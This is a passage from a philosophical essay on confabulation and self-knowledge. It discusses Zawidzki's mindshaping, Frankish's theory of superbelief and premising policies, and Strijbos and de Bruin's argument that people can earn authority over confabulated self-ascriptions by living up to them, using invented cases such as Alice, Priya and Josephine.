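Like McGeer, Zawidzki stresses that people can keep an attribution and criticise conduct that does not fit it. If someone declares that Team A will definitely beat Team B and then bets an enormous sum on Team B, others can still attribute the declared belief and criticise the bet. Descriptions of the weather don't work this way, since someone who has called a cloudy day sunny has to correct the description. Peters accepts that the betting example shows people using attributions to regulate each other, but adds that they may do so to make their predictions more reliable, so the example does not show whether mindshaping or mindreading is the more basic purpose. Zawidzki's explanation of confabulation needs only the weaker claim that regulation is one purpose of self-ascriptions.

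The account works less well for emotions, since a grieving person has no duty to produce evidence for her grief. Zawidzki instead explains emotions using the work of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that cultures teach their members to interpret vague bodily arousal as sadness or anger, and to behave accordingly. He acknowledges that Brandom's and Barrett's theories are highly controversial.

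Zawidzki calls concepts such as belief and desire "socio-cognitive tools". Someone who learns to use them gains a skill and also becomes easier to predict, like McGeer's chess player, whereas a calculator makes its user better at arithmetic but no easier to understand. The benefit depends on how many people share the tool, so a role that nobody else recognises would be of little use.

### Self-descriptions as software

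In *Self-interpretation as software*, Zawidzki (2018) asks why people's false conceptions of themselves persist. People with false beliefs about how to find food, make friends or stay safe do worse than people with true ones, so evolution, individual learning and culture tend to weed out false beliefs that guide action. People's conceptions of themselves also guide action, so one would expect the same processes to have removed the false ones. Yet decades of research suggest that many of these conceptions are false and very persistent.

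Zawidzki proposes judging self-conceptions by the benefits and drawbacks of what they get people to do, rather than by whether they are true. People judge a word processor in a similar way, by what it gets the computer to do and not by how accurately it describes the computer's circuits. He takes the idea partly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who writes about "cognitive tools" that help individuals think, but Zawidzki sees self-conceptions mainly as tools for dealing with other people.

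*Natural Born Jerks?* (Westra and Kelly 2024) gives an imaginary case of how this could work. Alice has long found the arguments for veganism persuasive without acting on them. Her friends start giving up animal products, and she suspects that they look down on her. On New Year's Day she announces online that, after a lot of thought, she is going vegan because she no longer wants any part in such cruelty. She keeps eating animal products in private until a friend finds her halfway through a meat pizza and gives her a disgusted look. The next time she is tempted, she remembers the look and orders the vegan pizza. Eventually she finds even the thought of meat unpleasant.

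Suppose that on New Year's Day Alice wanted only her friends' approval, as Westra and Kelly expect many readers to suspect. If she sincerely believes that her reason was cruelty to animals, she has confabulated. Her statement is still useful to her friends, because they know what to cook for her and can guess what she would say about a leather sofa or a trip to the races. People who give up meat over cruelty tend to object to other things as well. The true reason would have helped her friends less, because they could not have predicted from it what she would eat among strangers or what she would do once veganism went out of fashion.

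All this depends on Alice changing her behaviour. While she was eating meat in secret, friends who relied on her announcement were making a mistake, even if it did them no harm. A false self-description helps others coordinate with her only to the extent that she conforms to it.

Some false self-descriptions may persist because they do no harm, even if they aren't useful to anyone. A person with a false belief about food will soon go hungry, but a shopper who wrongly thinks she chose her stockings for the knit may never suffer for it. Zawidzki's explanation is more plausible for self-descriptions that other people rely on, as Alice's friends rely on hers. It would be stronger with evidence that people hold on to those more firmly than to harmless mistakes like the shopper's.

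The comparison with software also doesn't settle whose benefits and drawbacks count. The child who thinks she has no talent becomes easier to predict, and her teachers may find it convenient to expect little of her. Zawidzki's proposal allows for this, since he mentions drawbacks as well as benefits, but a self-description might persist because it suits everyone except the person who believes it.

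### Whether shaping depends on mindreading

Alice's friend had to notice that she was eating meat, and perhaps also that she looked guilty. Several critics think mindshaping always depends on mindreading in this way. Peters considers someone who makes a claim but seems unconvinced by it. Listeners will probably not hold her to it fully, so they must detect her doubt before they can work out what she has committed herself to.

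Peters also argues that people shape others more effectively when they sincerely believe their own attributions. He cites a 1975 experiment on littering in which Miller and colleagues repeatedly told some children that they were tidy and others that they ought to be. The first group littered much less, and the change lasted. The second improved only moderately and then went back to littering as much as the control group. This suggests that a confident description can change behavior more than an instruction can, but it does not show that the adults had to read the children's minds correctly for the description to work.

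Westra, who studies how people attribute character traits, finds that the child mindreads too. Three-year-olds are less inclined to believe speakers who sound unsure, and by age four children consider whether a speaker is ignorant or has been unreliable before. *Mindshaping and the intentional control of the mind* (2012) makes a similar point about self-regulation. It accepts that people can govern themselves powerfully through stories, which it calls "narrative control", but holds that people need a theoretical understanding of psychological states to control their own minds intentionally.

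In his 2026 keynote, Zawidzki acknowledged the most basic version of this objection, the bootstrapping challenge of explaining how shaping could have started without reliable mindreading. In his earlier work, he answers it by distinguishing attributing beliefs and desires in words from simpler abilities that infants and some animals have. Infants can recognize someone's goal without any concept of belief. As Huebner explains, they even treat boxes and teddy bears as agents that pursue goals efficiently. Zawidzki thinks abilities like these were enough to start shaping, and that accurate attribution of beliefs came later. Westra points out that this commits him to two separate systems of mindreading, a theory that many researchers dispute.

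Zawidzki also has to explain how people could regulate their own minds before they had concepts for them. He draws on experiments with rhesus macaques. A monkey sees a series of photographs and then has to pick the one familiar picture from a new set. A correct choice earns food and a wrong one earns nothing, but the monkey can decline to choose and receive a smaller reward. Macaques tend to decline when the pictures are harder to remember. The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks that a feeling of uncertainty guides them, although they have no concept of memory. Carruthers thinks that competition between two equally strong responses is enough to explain this behavior, if the monkey has learned to opt out when it hesitates.

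Zawidzki sides with Proust and suggests that shame, embarrassment or surprise at others' reactions could guide humans in a similar way. A child might learn when to call someone sad, and how to behave around them, by adjusting to such feelings. Zawidzki concedes that learning a language also takes complex social inferences.

This answers the question of origins better than it answers Peters. Adults who hear doubt in a speaker's voice are noticing her attitude to a particular claim, and it is hard to see how they could do that by tracking goals alone. Even if Zawidzki is right that mindshaping came first, he may still have to accept that mindshaping and mindreading now depend on each other. His explanation of false self-descriptions is compatible with that concession, since Alice's friend can read the guilt on her face and still hold her to her word.

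### Whether a useful self-description is true

Zawidzki holds that the self-conceptions he discusses are false, and he is trying to explain why they last. Another objection, that usefulness does not make a self-description true, is therefore aimed at a claim he does not make.

A harder problem is that Alice has to believe what she says. Peters observes that people cannot judge something true just by deciding to, and normally need something that looks like evidence. Alice could not sincerely claim to care about animals just because the claim would make it easier to invite her to dinner. If she came to see the claim as a way to manage her friendships, she might stop living by it, whereas software works whether or not anyone believes it. The comparison with software helps an outsider understand why Alice keeps her self-description, but it gives her no reason to think the description is correct.

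Zawidzki has also defended a position that gives truth a larger role. According to Peters, Zawidzki argued in 2016, as McGeer had in 1996, that self-ascriptions have "forward-looking truth conditions", so a speaker's later conduct can make them true. Peters finds this much more plausible for claims about oneself than for claims about others. The idea could apply to Alice's claim that she cares about animal suffering, if she does come to care, but not to her claim that this was why she gave up meat on New Year's Day.

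## Frankish on conscious belief as a policy of reasoning

Alice kept to her vegan diet partly because a friend had caught her eating pizza. Nobody could have held her to a silent resolution, but people sometimes keep those too. Keith Frankish's theory of belief explains how. In *Mind and Supermind* (2004), he argues that to believe something consciously is to have a premising policy, a commitment to use it as a premise in one's conscious reasoning. People follow such a policy because they want to.

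### Two kinds of belief

Frankish thinks the everyday word "belief" covers two kinds of mental state, much as "memory" covers several kinds that psychologists now study separately. Philosophers usually assume that belief is a single kind of state, which may be conscious or unconscious and strong or weak.

Basic beliefs, as Frankish calls them, work without conscious effort. A driver who slows down on a wet bend believes that the road may be slippery, even if she is busy talking to her passenger. Basic beliefs form without any decision, do not depend on language and come in degrees. Frankish regards them as dispositions, so the driver has this belief if she tends to act in ways that would make sense on a slippery road, given her other beliefs and her desires.

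Frankish calls the other kind superbeliefs. They are conscious and usually verbal, and a person either holds one or does not. Suppose the driver reads a weather warning, thinks it over and concludes that the mountain road is unsafe. She has made up her mind and can use her conclusion to plan another route. Desires have the same two forms. Frankish calls the two levels the basic mind and the supermind. The supermind is slow but flexible, so it is most useful when quicker basic processes fail to solve a problem.

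Beliefs at the two levels can conflict. In a published exchange about Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Frankish discusses Juliet, an imaginary academic from the work of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Juliet has studied the evidence on racial differences in intelligence, is convinced that there are none, and argues strongly for that view. Yet she is surprised when a black student does well, and she consistently gives black students lower grades.

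Frankish points out that Juliet's conscious belief and her bias can each affect both what she says and what she does. She may campaign for fair grading rules and follow them herself, while her bias may show in a remark that some student isn't very bright. In his view, the conscious belief guides her only when she recalls it, and the bias guides her the rest of the time. If he is right, people who want to live up to what they say about themselves have to remember it at the right moment, which is often the hard part.

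### Cohen's acceptance and Dennett's opinion

Frankish (1998) first wrote about "virtual beliefs", which people form actively, typically with the help of language. He identified these beliefs with premising policies. He built the idea from the work of the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Daniel Dennett.

Cohen distinguishes believing something from accepting it. In the chapter *The premising machine*, Frankish (2004) quotes Cohen's definition, on which accepting that p, where p is any proposition, is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". Someone with this policy uses p as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context. For example, a club treasurer who accepts that costs will rise by three per cent puts that figure into the budget and works out the membership fee from it.

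Dennett separates beliefs from opinions. Toribio, in the review *Mind and Supermind. By Keith Frankish*, explains that a creature's beliefs, in Dennett's sense, depend on the pattern of its non-verbal actions, so animals have them too. People form opinions when they make up their minds, which involves assenting to a sentence. Frankish agrees with the distinction but complains that Dennett makes opinion a "cognitive side-show" with no direct part in reasoning or action. What Frankish calls a superbelief commits a person to think and act in certain ways as well as to say certain things.

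Superbeliefs are acceptances, but many acceptances are not beliefs. In *Superbelief and the supermind*, Frankish (2004) imagines a lawyer called Ally who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent without believing it. She reasons from his innocence when she plans the defence, but at home she might reason differently if he offered to look after her savings. A person with a superbelief uses it as a premise wherever it is relevant, and normally adopted it because she was seeking the truth.

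A person may find it hard to tell which of these she has. In *Delusions, Levels of Belief, and Non-doxastic Acceptances* (2011), Frankish says the difference lies in her motives for adopting the premise, which are typically unconscious. He suggests that some people with delusions may have accepted them because they meet an emotional need, without realising this is why. Someone who gives a flattering explanation of her own conduct could be in a similar position.

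Frankish argues in *Deciding to Believe Again* (2007) that people can form beliefs directly, but he rejects the strong version of the claim that they can do so at will. Ally, for example, cannot come to believe in her client's innocence just because it would make her job more pleasant.

### How a policy leads to action

A premising policy would be useless if nothing made people carry it out. Frankish holds that the basic mind makes them do so. He gives a detailed example in *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, a blog post about people whose behaviour shows a prejudice they sincerely reject.

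Jo unconsciously believes that black people are less trustworthy than white people. She reflects on the evidence, finds a strong case that both groups are equally trustworthy, and tells herself so. This may not remove the old belief, which could be deeply rooted. But by telling herself that the groups are equally trustworthy, she commits herself to upholding the view and acting on it, and she naturally comes to believe that she has made this commitment. If she also wants to keep her commitments, she now has a motive to act without bias.

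Jo then has to choose between two highly recommended builders, Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is black. She wants the more trustworthy builder, and this desire, together with her biased belief, inclines her towards Peter. Her desire to keep her commitment inclines her to choose impartially, perhaps by tossing a coin. She will do so only if this second desire is stronger, and it may have to be very strong, since wanting a trustworthy builder is perfectly reasonable. Frankish says that people ordinarily call such commitments principles and call the desire to stick to them willpower.

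Jo doesn't have to think explicitly about her commitment. She can reason that the two men are equally trustworthy and both have good references, so a coin toss would be fair. Her basic desire to keep the commitment and her basic beliefs about what it requires lead her to reason this way and act on the result. Frankish accepts that some actions therefore have two explanations, one citing conscious reasons and the other citing basic beliefs and desires. He says they don't compete, because they describe the same person at different levels.

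This also gives him an account of weakness of will, or akrasia, in which people act against their own conclusions about what to do. Philosophers have found it hard to see how a single rational agent could do this, and some have suggested that the mind contains several agents in conflict. Frankish's account requires only one agent with two levels of mind.

A smoker who decides to quit adopts a policy of reasoning from the premise that he should not smoke and acting accordingly. When a friend offers him a cigarette, he takes it because his basic desire for it is stronger than his basic desire to keep to the policy. Hutto (2007) explains in the review *Mind and Supermind, by Keith Frankish* that the smoker has gone back on a commitment but has not been irrational at the basic level, because he did what he most wanted. Self-deception works in much the same way. Someone may have a policy of following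 the evidence but drop it when the evidence concerns his marriage, because his desire not to know is stronger.

In *Further applications*, Frankish (2004) says he will only sketch how the theory applies to these puzzles, without arguing that it is better than its rivals. The theory's main attraction is that it allows the smoker to be sincere. He can have a real policy and still break it, just as people can break a real diet. But if he smoked every time anyone offered him a cigarette, it would be hard to say what his policy consisted in. Frankish allows for lapses from lack of motivation or competence, and says that after egregious failure others will doubt that the commitment was sincere and withdraw the belief ascription. He does not say exactly how egregious the failure must be, and McGeer has the same difficulty saying when someone loses her authority.

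### A policy that starts with a confabulation

Jo's commitment began with evidence about other people, whereas a confabulator starts with a false explanation of her own past choice. Applying Frankish's theory to the confabulator therefore extends it beyond these examples, but several of his remarks suggest how this might work.

Frankish holds that when people ascribe superbeliefs to themselves, they are "committing or recommitting" themselves to having those beliefs. They have the authority of someone making a sincere commitment, but only over the supermind, and they can be sincerely wrong about their basic beliefs. If Jo focuses on what she says and overlooks how she behaves, she may conclude that she has no biased belief. Frankish says she is not lying, "though she is wrong". He doesn't call this confabulation in the post, but it comes close to the usual definition.

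In *How we know our conscious minds*, Frankish (2009) adds that people know their unconscious thoughts by interpreting themselves, and know their conscious thoughts by introspection. If so, confabulation would be a particular danger when people are asked about a choice that the basic mind has made. The stocking shoppers were asked such a question.

Suppose Priya is hiring a receptionist. She interviews two people and picks Tom only because she saw him last, though she is unaware of this. When a colleague asks her why, she says, "He's patient, and patience matters most in this job." She is sincere, but her explanation is a confabulation, because she never compared the candidates' patience and it had no influence on her choice.

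Priya has little use for the claim about Tom as a premise, since she has already hired him. The claim that patience matters most is more useful. If she thinks she has made up her mind about it, on Frankish's theory she has a new policy, along with a basic belief that she is committed to it. He says a sincere avowal, made with understanding, is normally enough to show such a commitment, whether or not the person made it in response to evidence. So Priya's policy can be real even though it originated in confabulation.

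Six months later, Tom leaves and Priya has to replace him. She likes Leo, a funny man who interrupted her several times, and she has no strong feelings about Nadia, who listened carefully. Her basic inclination is to hire Leo. Then she remembers her view that patience matters most, reasons that Nadia is more patient, and concludes that she should hire Nadia. If her desire to stick to that view is stronger than her wish to work with Leo, she hires Nadia, and this time patience really has influenced her choice.

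This could fail if Priya said the first thing that came into her head and forgot it, or if she remembers it but wants Leo more. Frankish suggests that reminding Jo of her reasons for making the commitment would help her keep it, but Priya can't be reminded in this way because she never weighed any reasons. This may matter less than it seems, because confabulated reasons tend to be plausible. If someone asks her why patience is so important in a receptionist, she will probably think of a good answer.

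Repetition could make the policy less necessary. Frankish thinks that using a proposition in conscious reasoning may gradually produce a basic belief with the same content. After a few more rounds of hiring, Priya might start to favor patient candidates without remembering that she ever had a view about them.

### Carruthers's objection

Peter Carruthers, who thinks that people know their own attitudes only by interpreting themselves, argues that such commitments are not beliefs or decisions. He discusses the issue in *The illusion of conscious will* (2007).

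Suppose a man says to himself, "I'll phone my mother tonight." On Frankish's account, he phones her because he believes that he has committed himself to phoning and wants to keep his commitments. But a decision is supposed to settle what a person will do, without any further reasoning about whether to do it. Carruthers argues that the silent sentence doesn't settle this, because it leads to the call only with the help of that belief and desire. If anything counts as the decision, it is the unconscious process that combines them. The same goes for judgements. Judging that the road is unsafe should be enough to make that available as a premise, without a desire to treat it as true.

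Carruthers concludes that people have no conscious beliefs or decisions. They do have conscious images, especially of speech, which affect the unconscious attitudes that guide reasoning and action. In *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, he applies this view to what many psychologists call System 2, which is slow, deliberate reasoning, as opposed to the fast, automatic processes of System 1. Someone who has learned a valid rule and recalls it while reflecting will reason correctly, and Carruthers thinks that images are enough to explain how.

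Frankish replied in *Dual systems and dual attitudes*, which proposes that System 2 attitudes are virtual attitudes that System 1 attitudes partly realise. On this view, the man's belief that he has made a commitment and his desire to keep it partly make up his decision, so it is no objection that the decision works through them. Long division, an example Frankish uses elsewhere, shows how this could be. A person divides one large number by another by doing a series of small sums that take little thought, and it would be odd to say that she therefore never did the division.

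This reply is convincing about reasoning, but Carruthers can still say the man has not decided anything if his commitment has to compete with his other desires when evening comes. That seems too strict, since ordinary decisions often do. Someone who has decided to get up at six may have to argue with herself again when the alarm goes off, and few people would say she had not decided the night before. Part of the disagreement is about how much a decision has to settle.

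In the post about Jo, Frankish instead accepts Carruthers's view for the sake of argument. Jo then has no unbiased belief, conscious or unconscious. She has only the belief that she has committed herself, which Frankish argues will affect her behaviour in much the same way as an unbiased belief would. According to the 2004 theory, Jo can be expressing a real superbelief when she says "I believe that they are equally trustworthy", but if Carruthers is right, her statement is false, even if she goes on to treat everyone fairly.

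### Doubts about the two levels

Toribio also questions Frankish's claim that all conscious beliefs are all-or-nothing and all unconscious ones a matter of degree. People can be more confident of some conscious beliefs than of others. In his 2011 article, Frankish replied to a similar point from Bortolotti. He grants that people can be more or less committed to a premise, but says that they have either adopted it or not. A manager can be unsure whether patience matters most and still adopt that as a premise. This reply is reasonable for policies, but it doesn't show that every conscious belief is a policy.

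Marley-Payne thinks that two kinds of belief are too few. Besides conflicts between words and deeds, he sees conflicts between what people say and what they picture, and between their snap judgements and their considered ones. He suggests that a person believes something relative to a task, so Juliet might believe in equality for the purpose of debating but not for the purpose of grading. Frankish replies that acceptance can be limited to certain contexts in this way, as Ally's is, but that belief proper cannot. Marley-Payne's view describes Juliet's inconsistency well, but Frankish better explains why she would regard her grading as a failure, since on his view she adopted the premise for every context, including grading.

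Hutto's deeper objection is that following a policy requires basic beliefs and desires about the policy, which are rather sophisticated things for the basic mind, an unconscious system of dispositions, to contain. He doubts that "belief" and "desire" are the right terms for that system at all. Frankish says that his account of the basic mind can be detached from the rest of the theory, but Hutto replies that the supermind could not work as described without such basic attitudes.

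Frankish can answer that a basic desire to keep a policy is only a disposition, and that people often keep their promises without thinking about promising. But if Priya's desire to keep to her policy is only a tendency to keep to it, it does little to explain why she hired Nadia. Toribio similarly complains that Frankish never says exactly what it means for the basic mind to realise the supermind. People may still follow premising policies, but these objections show that Frankish has yet to explain fully how.

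### Keeping a commitment without an audience

Frankish's theory avoids the breakfast objection to McGeer's theory. The man who says he believes the Yankees won can already have that superbelief at breakfast, because he has adopted the policy of reasoning from it. He can have it then even if he doesn't keep to the policy for the rest of the day.

The theories also differ about what holds people to their word. In McGeer's account it is largely other people, whereas Frankish's Jo can make her commitment in inner speech and keep it without telling anyone. Her commitment depends on desire, so it is unclear whether something that can state a policy but may want nothing, such as a language model, could commit itself in the same way.

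It also makes the commitment easy to escape. If Priya stops caring about consistency, nothing in Frankish's mechanism will make her hire Nadia, even though she would be breaking the rules of her own policy, since adopting a premise commits a person to reasoning and acting on it properly. Her colleague could put pressure on her by asking what had happened to patience. This might give her a new reason to keep her word, such as avoiding embarrassment, or remind her of a view she still wanted to uphold.

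Frankish draws predictions from the role he gives to desire. Reminding people like Jo of their reasons, or getting them to think about integrity and self-discipline, should make them less biased. Encouraging them to trust their gut feelings should make them more biased. An experimenter could test this on people who believed that nobody would see their answers. If the reminders still worked, that would support Frankish's claim that people can hold themselves to a commitment, although they may well have learned to care about commitments from others who held them to theirs.

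## How a confabulated reason can become true

Priya can hire patient receptionists for the rest of her career without making it true that she chose Tom for his patience. She may still become someone who cares a lot about patience, which is roughly what she told her colleague she was. Strijbos and de Bruin argue, in articles from 2015 and 2019, that people in her position can earn first-person authority by living up to what they said. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

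1. A person's authority over what they say about their own mind depends partly on whether their later conduct fits it.
2. People can bring their later conduct into line with a self-ascription even if they confabulated it.
3. A confabulated self-ascription can therefore earn authority.

The premise about authority comes from McGeer. Strijbos and de Bruin offer only an imaginary case, not data, to show that people can live up to a confabulation. In *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, Jefferson (2018) gives one reason to expect people to do so: they feel pressure to act consistently with motives they have claimed.

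### Josephine

De Bruin and Strijbos imagine a woman called Josephine who takes part in the stocking survey. She picks the pair on the far right because of its position, but sincerely explains that she prefers its knitting pattern. From then on she buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to her friends. When someone tells her that the pair's position caused her choice, she replies that she had never thought about stockings before the survey, but that she noticed the beautiful pattern there and remembers it whenever she needs a new pair.

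The four pairs in the real survey were identical, so if Josephine's reason was that her pair had a better knit than the other three, she could never have lived up to it. In the 2015 version of the story, where the shopper has no name, Strijbos and de Bruin avoid this problem by supposing that the pairs differed and that position still determined her choice.

Bortolotti has a similar case based on the nightgowns, which did differ from one another. Freya picks a nightgown because it is on the right but says she chose it for its softness. It is softer than the others, although that did not influence her choice. Freya has confabulated, but she has named a real feature and can look for it the next time she buys a nightgown. For the same reason, it is best to assume that Josephine's stockings differed too.

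### What her purchases can make true

Josephine's explanation suggests that the pattern caused her choice and that she already preferred it when she chose. It also leads people to expect that she will keep preferring it. These claims are usually true together, so people seldom need to separate them, but one can be true when another is false, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose Josephine always goes to a shop that sells four designs of stockings at the same price and rearranges them every day. In the two years before the survey she bought 20 pairs, and 5 had the pattern, about what she would have got by choosing at random. In the two years after it she bought another 20, and 18 had the pattern. The patterned stockings were on the far right on only 5 of those later visits. She bought them all 5 times, and also on 13 of the 15 visits when they were somewhere else. If she had taken the right-hand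 pair every time, she would have bought only 5 patterned pairs, so by any ordinary standard she now prefers the pattern.

None of this changes what caused Josephine's choice at the survey. If the interviewer had put the patterned pair on the far left, she would have picked a different pair, and that remains true however many patterned pairs she buys afterwards.

It is harder to say whether she already preferred the pattern when she chose. Her earlier purchases suggest that she didn't, and the later ones are weak evidence either way, because she may have acquired the preference in between. Suppose her sister also took part, and had bought 18 patterned pairs out of 20 both before and after the survey. The sister very probably did prefer the pattern, but position could still have caused her choice that day, perhaps because she was in a hurry and hardly looked. Her explanation would then be false,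 even though she really had the preference she cited. If a neighbour gave the same explanation but her patterned purchases only went from 5 to 6, she would not have made it true that she prefers the pattern.

| | Patterned pairs out of 20, before and after | Did the pattern cause the choice? | Did she prefer it when she chose? | Does she prefer it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josephine | 5, then 18 | No | Probably not | Yes |
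| Her sister | 18, then 18 | No | Probably | Yes |
| The neighbour | 5, then 6 | No | Probably not | No |

### A single statement and its type

To describe what Josephine gains, De Bruin and Strijbos distinguish a type of self-ascription from its tokens, the particular occasions on which someone makes it. If she says "I'm hungry" at noon and again at six, she produces two tokens of one type, and one may be true and the other false. At the survey she produced a token of the type "I like the knitting pattern of panty hoses of this kind". They deny that she had authority over that token as her reason for choosing, because it rested entirely on a false claim about the past. But she can gain authority over later tokens by buying the stockings. If she does, and says the same thing to a shop assistant two years later, he has good reason to believe her.

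The distinction also fills a gap in the argument. Because authority depends only partly on later conduct, a false claim about the past might have permanently discredited a self-ascription. If de Bruin and Strijbos are right, the false claim discredits only what Josephine said at the survey.

This works because the type of statement they chose is about what Josephine likes. "I picked that pair for its knit" is about why she made one past choice at the survey, so it is false every time she says it. But she can live up to the general preference that her explanation relied on, much as Priya can live up to her view that patience matters.

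In 2015, Strijbos and de Bruin wrote of the shopper's judgement that "she has made it true ever since", and suggested that she might really have made that judgement at the time of the survey, though on the wrong evidence. In a footnote, they considered whether she had confabulated at all. Perhaps she had stumbled on her preference during the experiment, in a way she did not fully understand, and so did choose the pair for its pattern. By 2019, however, de Bruin and Strijbos accepted that later conduct "cannot post hoc miraculously make a false backward-looking claim true".

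The later view is better, because the footnote conflicts with their own assumption that position determined the choice. But part of the earlier idea can be saved. Josephine may have pointed to the pair because of its position, looked at it properly when the interviewer asked her why, and started to like the pattern before she finished answering. "I like this pattern" would then have been true when she said it. If the interviewer had offered her a different pair, the pattern would have been her reason for refusing, but it still wasn't her reason for pointing. Similarly, someone who takes up running on a doctor's orders may keep it up for the company, which explains why she runs now but not why she started.

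### Changing one's conduct or one's words

Josephine regulated herself upward by changing what she bought to fit what she had said. Downward self-regulation would mean changing what she said instead. The overworked partner in one of de Bruin's examples does this after several failed attempts to work less, by admitting that they do not want the relationship enough to change.

Josephine could also regulate herself downward, by repeating the survey and attributing her choice to position. As de Bruin and Strijbos point out, this would not give her authority over her original explanation. It would improve her general standing as someone who knows what influences her, and it might even make her claim to like the pattern more credible, because she would know when not to rely on it. But only upward self-regulation can make a confabulated preference true, because downward self-regulation replaces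 the false account with a better one.

People could abuse downward self-regulation by changing their story whenever it suited them. De Bruin and Strijbos look for "self-know-how", the skill of dealing well with mismatches between one's words and deeds. It includes admitting mistakes and taking an interest in one's own inconsistencies, while having enough confidence not to doubt everything one says. They do not expect perfect consistency, and they think that someone who always explains away inconsistencies will arouse suspicion. Bulstrode, McGeer's self-deceived banker, would show little self-know-how, although he always had a reason that fitted what he did.

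Self-know-how also helps answer an objection in *Reshaping Normalcy* (Fernández Castro and Núñez de Prado-Gordillo 2026), a set of symposium abstracts. Manuel Almagro Holgado and Miguel Núñez de Prado-Gordillo argue there that people should not always trust self-ascriptions by default. One of their examples is self-stigma, in which people describe themselves in harmful ways that hinder their self-understanding. A woman with a psychiatric diagnosis might say that she isn't the sort of person who can hold down a job, and then stop applying for jobs. Her conduct fits her words, but her friends would be wrong to simply accept what she says. De Bruin and Strijbos can reply that harsh self-criticism and rigidity also undermine a person's authority. This reply is reasonable, but it means that acting in line with a self-ascription is not always enough to earn authority.

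### Patients who cannot do either

Strijbos and de Bruin developed their account partly to explain why confabulation in some patients is so much more disturbing than the stocking shoppers' mistakes. People with Korsakoff's syndrome have severe amnesia and make up reasons as they go along. A patient might say that he can't stay for lunch because he has promised to meet his brother. He cannot regulate himself upward because he soon forgets what he said, and he cannot regulate himself downward because he doesn't realise that his memory is failing and so sees nothing to correct. Strijbos and de Bruin note that such patients do not keep journals or ask others to help them remember, which people who knew they had a bad memory might do.

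They also discuss Mrs M, a 76-year-old patient of the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. A stroke had paralysed her left side, but she insisted that she could use both hands and that they were equally strong. She knew what day it was, and she pointed at a student with her right hand when Ramachandran asked her to. When he asked her to point with her left hand, she did nothing. He asked why, and she said she didn't want to.

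Mrs M. couldn't regulate herself upward, because no effort would move her arm. Most people would have regulated themselves downward at once by admitting that the arm didn't work, but she kept denying it. De Bruin and Strijbos stress that she lost authority only on this subject. In *Self-know-how and the Gap between Saying and Doing*, a summary of their later article, they attribute much of the damage in such cases to how patients respond when others confront them.

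Mrs M.'s claim that she could use her left hand is an odd test of first-person authority, because it is about her body and anyone could check it. Her statement that she didn't want to point is a better test. Someone who says this can normally show that she meant it by pointing when she does want to, but Mrs M. could not.

Strijbos and de Bruin suggest that we might also call it confabulation when people attribute a judgement to themselves and cannot bring their later behaviour into line with it. This partly fits the patients, but it would also mean, strangely, that whether a shopper confabulated on Tuesday could depend on what she bought the following year. It seems simpler to keep the usual definition and say that people who cannot regulate themselves lose authority.

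### What other people can check

Scaife would object that Josephine can't tell whether she is confabulating. He compares his scepticism with the worry that I might be a brain in a vat, which nobody can rule out, but says there is plenty of evidence that people confabulate and none that anyone is a brain in a vat. Josephine can't go by how sure she feels either, since people who confabulated in the choice-blindness experiments showed no loss of confidence.

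De Bruin and Strijbos reply that other people help us regulate ourselves. They can point out when our actions don't match our words, and can tell us about influences we haven't noticed. A friend who goes shopping with Josephine can see whether she buys the pattern, but can't see what caused her choice at the survey. Even Nisbett and Wilson inferred the position effect from the whole group's choices, and could not be certain that it influenced any one shopper. The reply doesn't resolve Scaife's doubts about the causes of past choices, but those doubts are no reason to question whether Josephine likes the pattern now.

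People also have to accept correction when they get it. In one choice-blindness experiment, 85 per cent of the participants who had missed a secret switch of pictures believed they would notice such a switch. Some doubted the researchers when told about it. De Bruin and Strijbos expect that a video of the switch would change their minds. This is plausible, and it would clearly distinguish them from Mrs M., who was not persuaded even with her own motionless arm in front of her.

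### Roberto, Sylvia and the missing judgement

Bortolotti defends the shoppers in another way. She holds that Roberto, who wrongly says he chose his stockings for their brightness, knows what he chose just as well as Sylvia, who really did choose hers for that reason. A shopper's later conduct also doesn't have to match the reason he gave. If he praises the texture of one pair and ignores texture next time, this shows only that his preferences about stockings have not settled.

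De Bruin and Strijbos object that she cannot tell Roberto from Sylvia. The two differ in whether the belief about brightness came before or after the choice, and the experiments give reason to doubt what shoppers say about that. This is a good point about evidence, but the two may still differ in a way nobody can detect.

They also doubt that Sylvia should have authority if her belief never shows in her later behavior. They admit that nobody will hold her to strict standards about stockings. But people would expect much more from someone who says she loves her children equally or thinks discrimination is wrong.

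Comparing Sylvia with Josephine suggests that each side is right about something. Sylvia explains her choice truthfully but may never buy bright stockings again, while Josephine's explanation is false but others can easily choose a present for her. Bortolotti is mainly interested in what people know about their attitudes and choices, whereas de Bruin and Strijbos want to know whether others can rely on what those people say.

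Carruthers raises the more radical possibility that Roberto never judged his pair to be the best, but pointed to it and attributed the judgement to himself afterwards. If so, he confabulated the judgement as well as the reason for it. Bortolotti can't rule this out by saying that Roberto is sincere, because he would be equally sincere about a judgement he had never made.

Some philosophers reply that people know many of their thoughts directly and have to interpret themselves only in some cases. Carruthers answers in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (National Humanities Center, 2011) that these philosophers would need a principled account of when people do each.

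It was already doubtful that Josephine had a view about the pattern when she pointed. If Carruthers is right, she probably had none, but that makes no difference to whether she prefers the pattern now. He could add that she is right about her present taste only because she can infer it from the stockings she has bought, which her sister could do just as well. But if someone in an unfamiliar shop asked whether she liked a pair of stockings, she would normally answer by looking at them, not by counting her previous purchases.

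### Trust and knowledge

A critic might say that de Bruin and Strijbos have changed the subject. The experiments seemed to show that people don't know why they do things, and saying that people can still be trustworthy doesn't answer that. But de Bruin and Strijbos say openly that they are interested in authority and not primarily in self-knowledge, and whether authority can survive without self-knowledge is worth finding out.

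But the critic has a point about what people often want from an explanation. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* argues that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes knowledgeably. If there is such an obligation, Josephine failed to meet it at the survey, and how she shops later doesn't change that. This hardly matters with stockings, but it matters more to the candidate who lost the receptionist's job to Tom. If she asks Priya why and is falsely told that Tom was more patient, she may waste months trying to seem more patient at interviews. Priya's later conduct helps the people who go on working with her, but not that candidate.

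### When the real cause keeps operating

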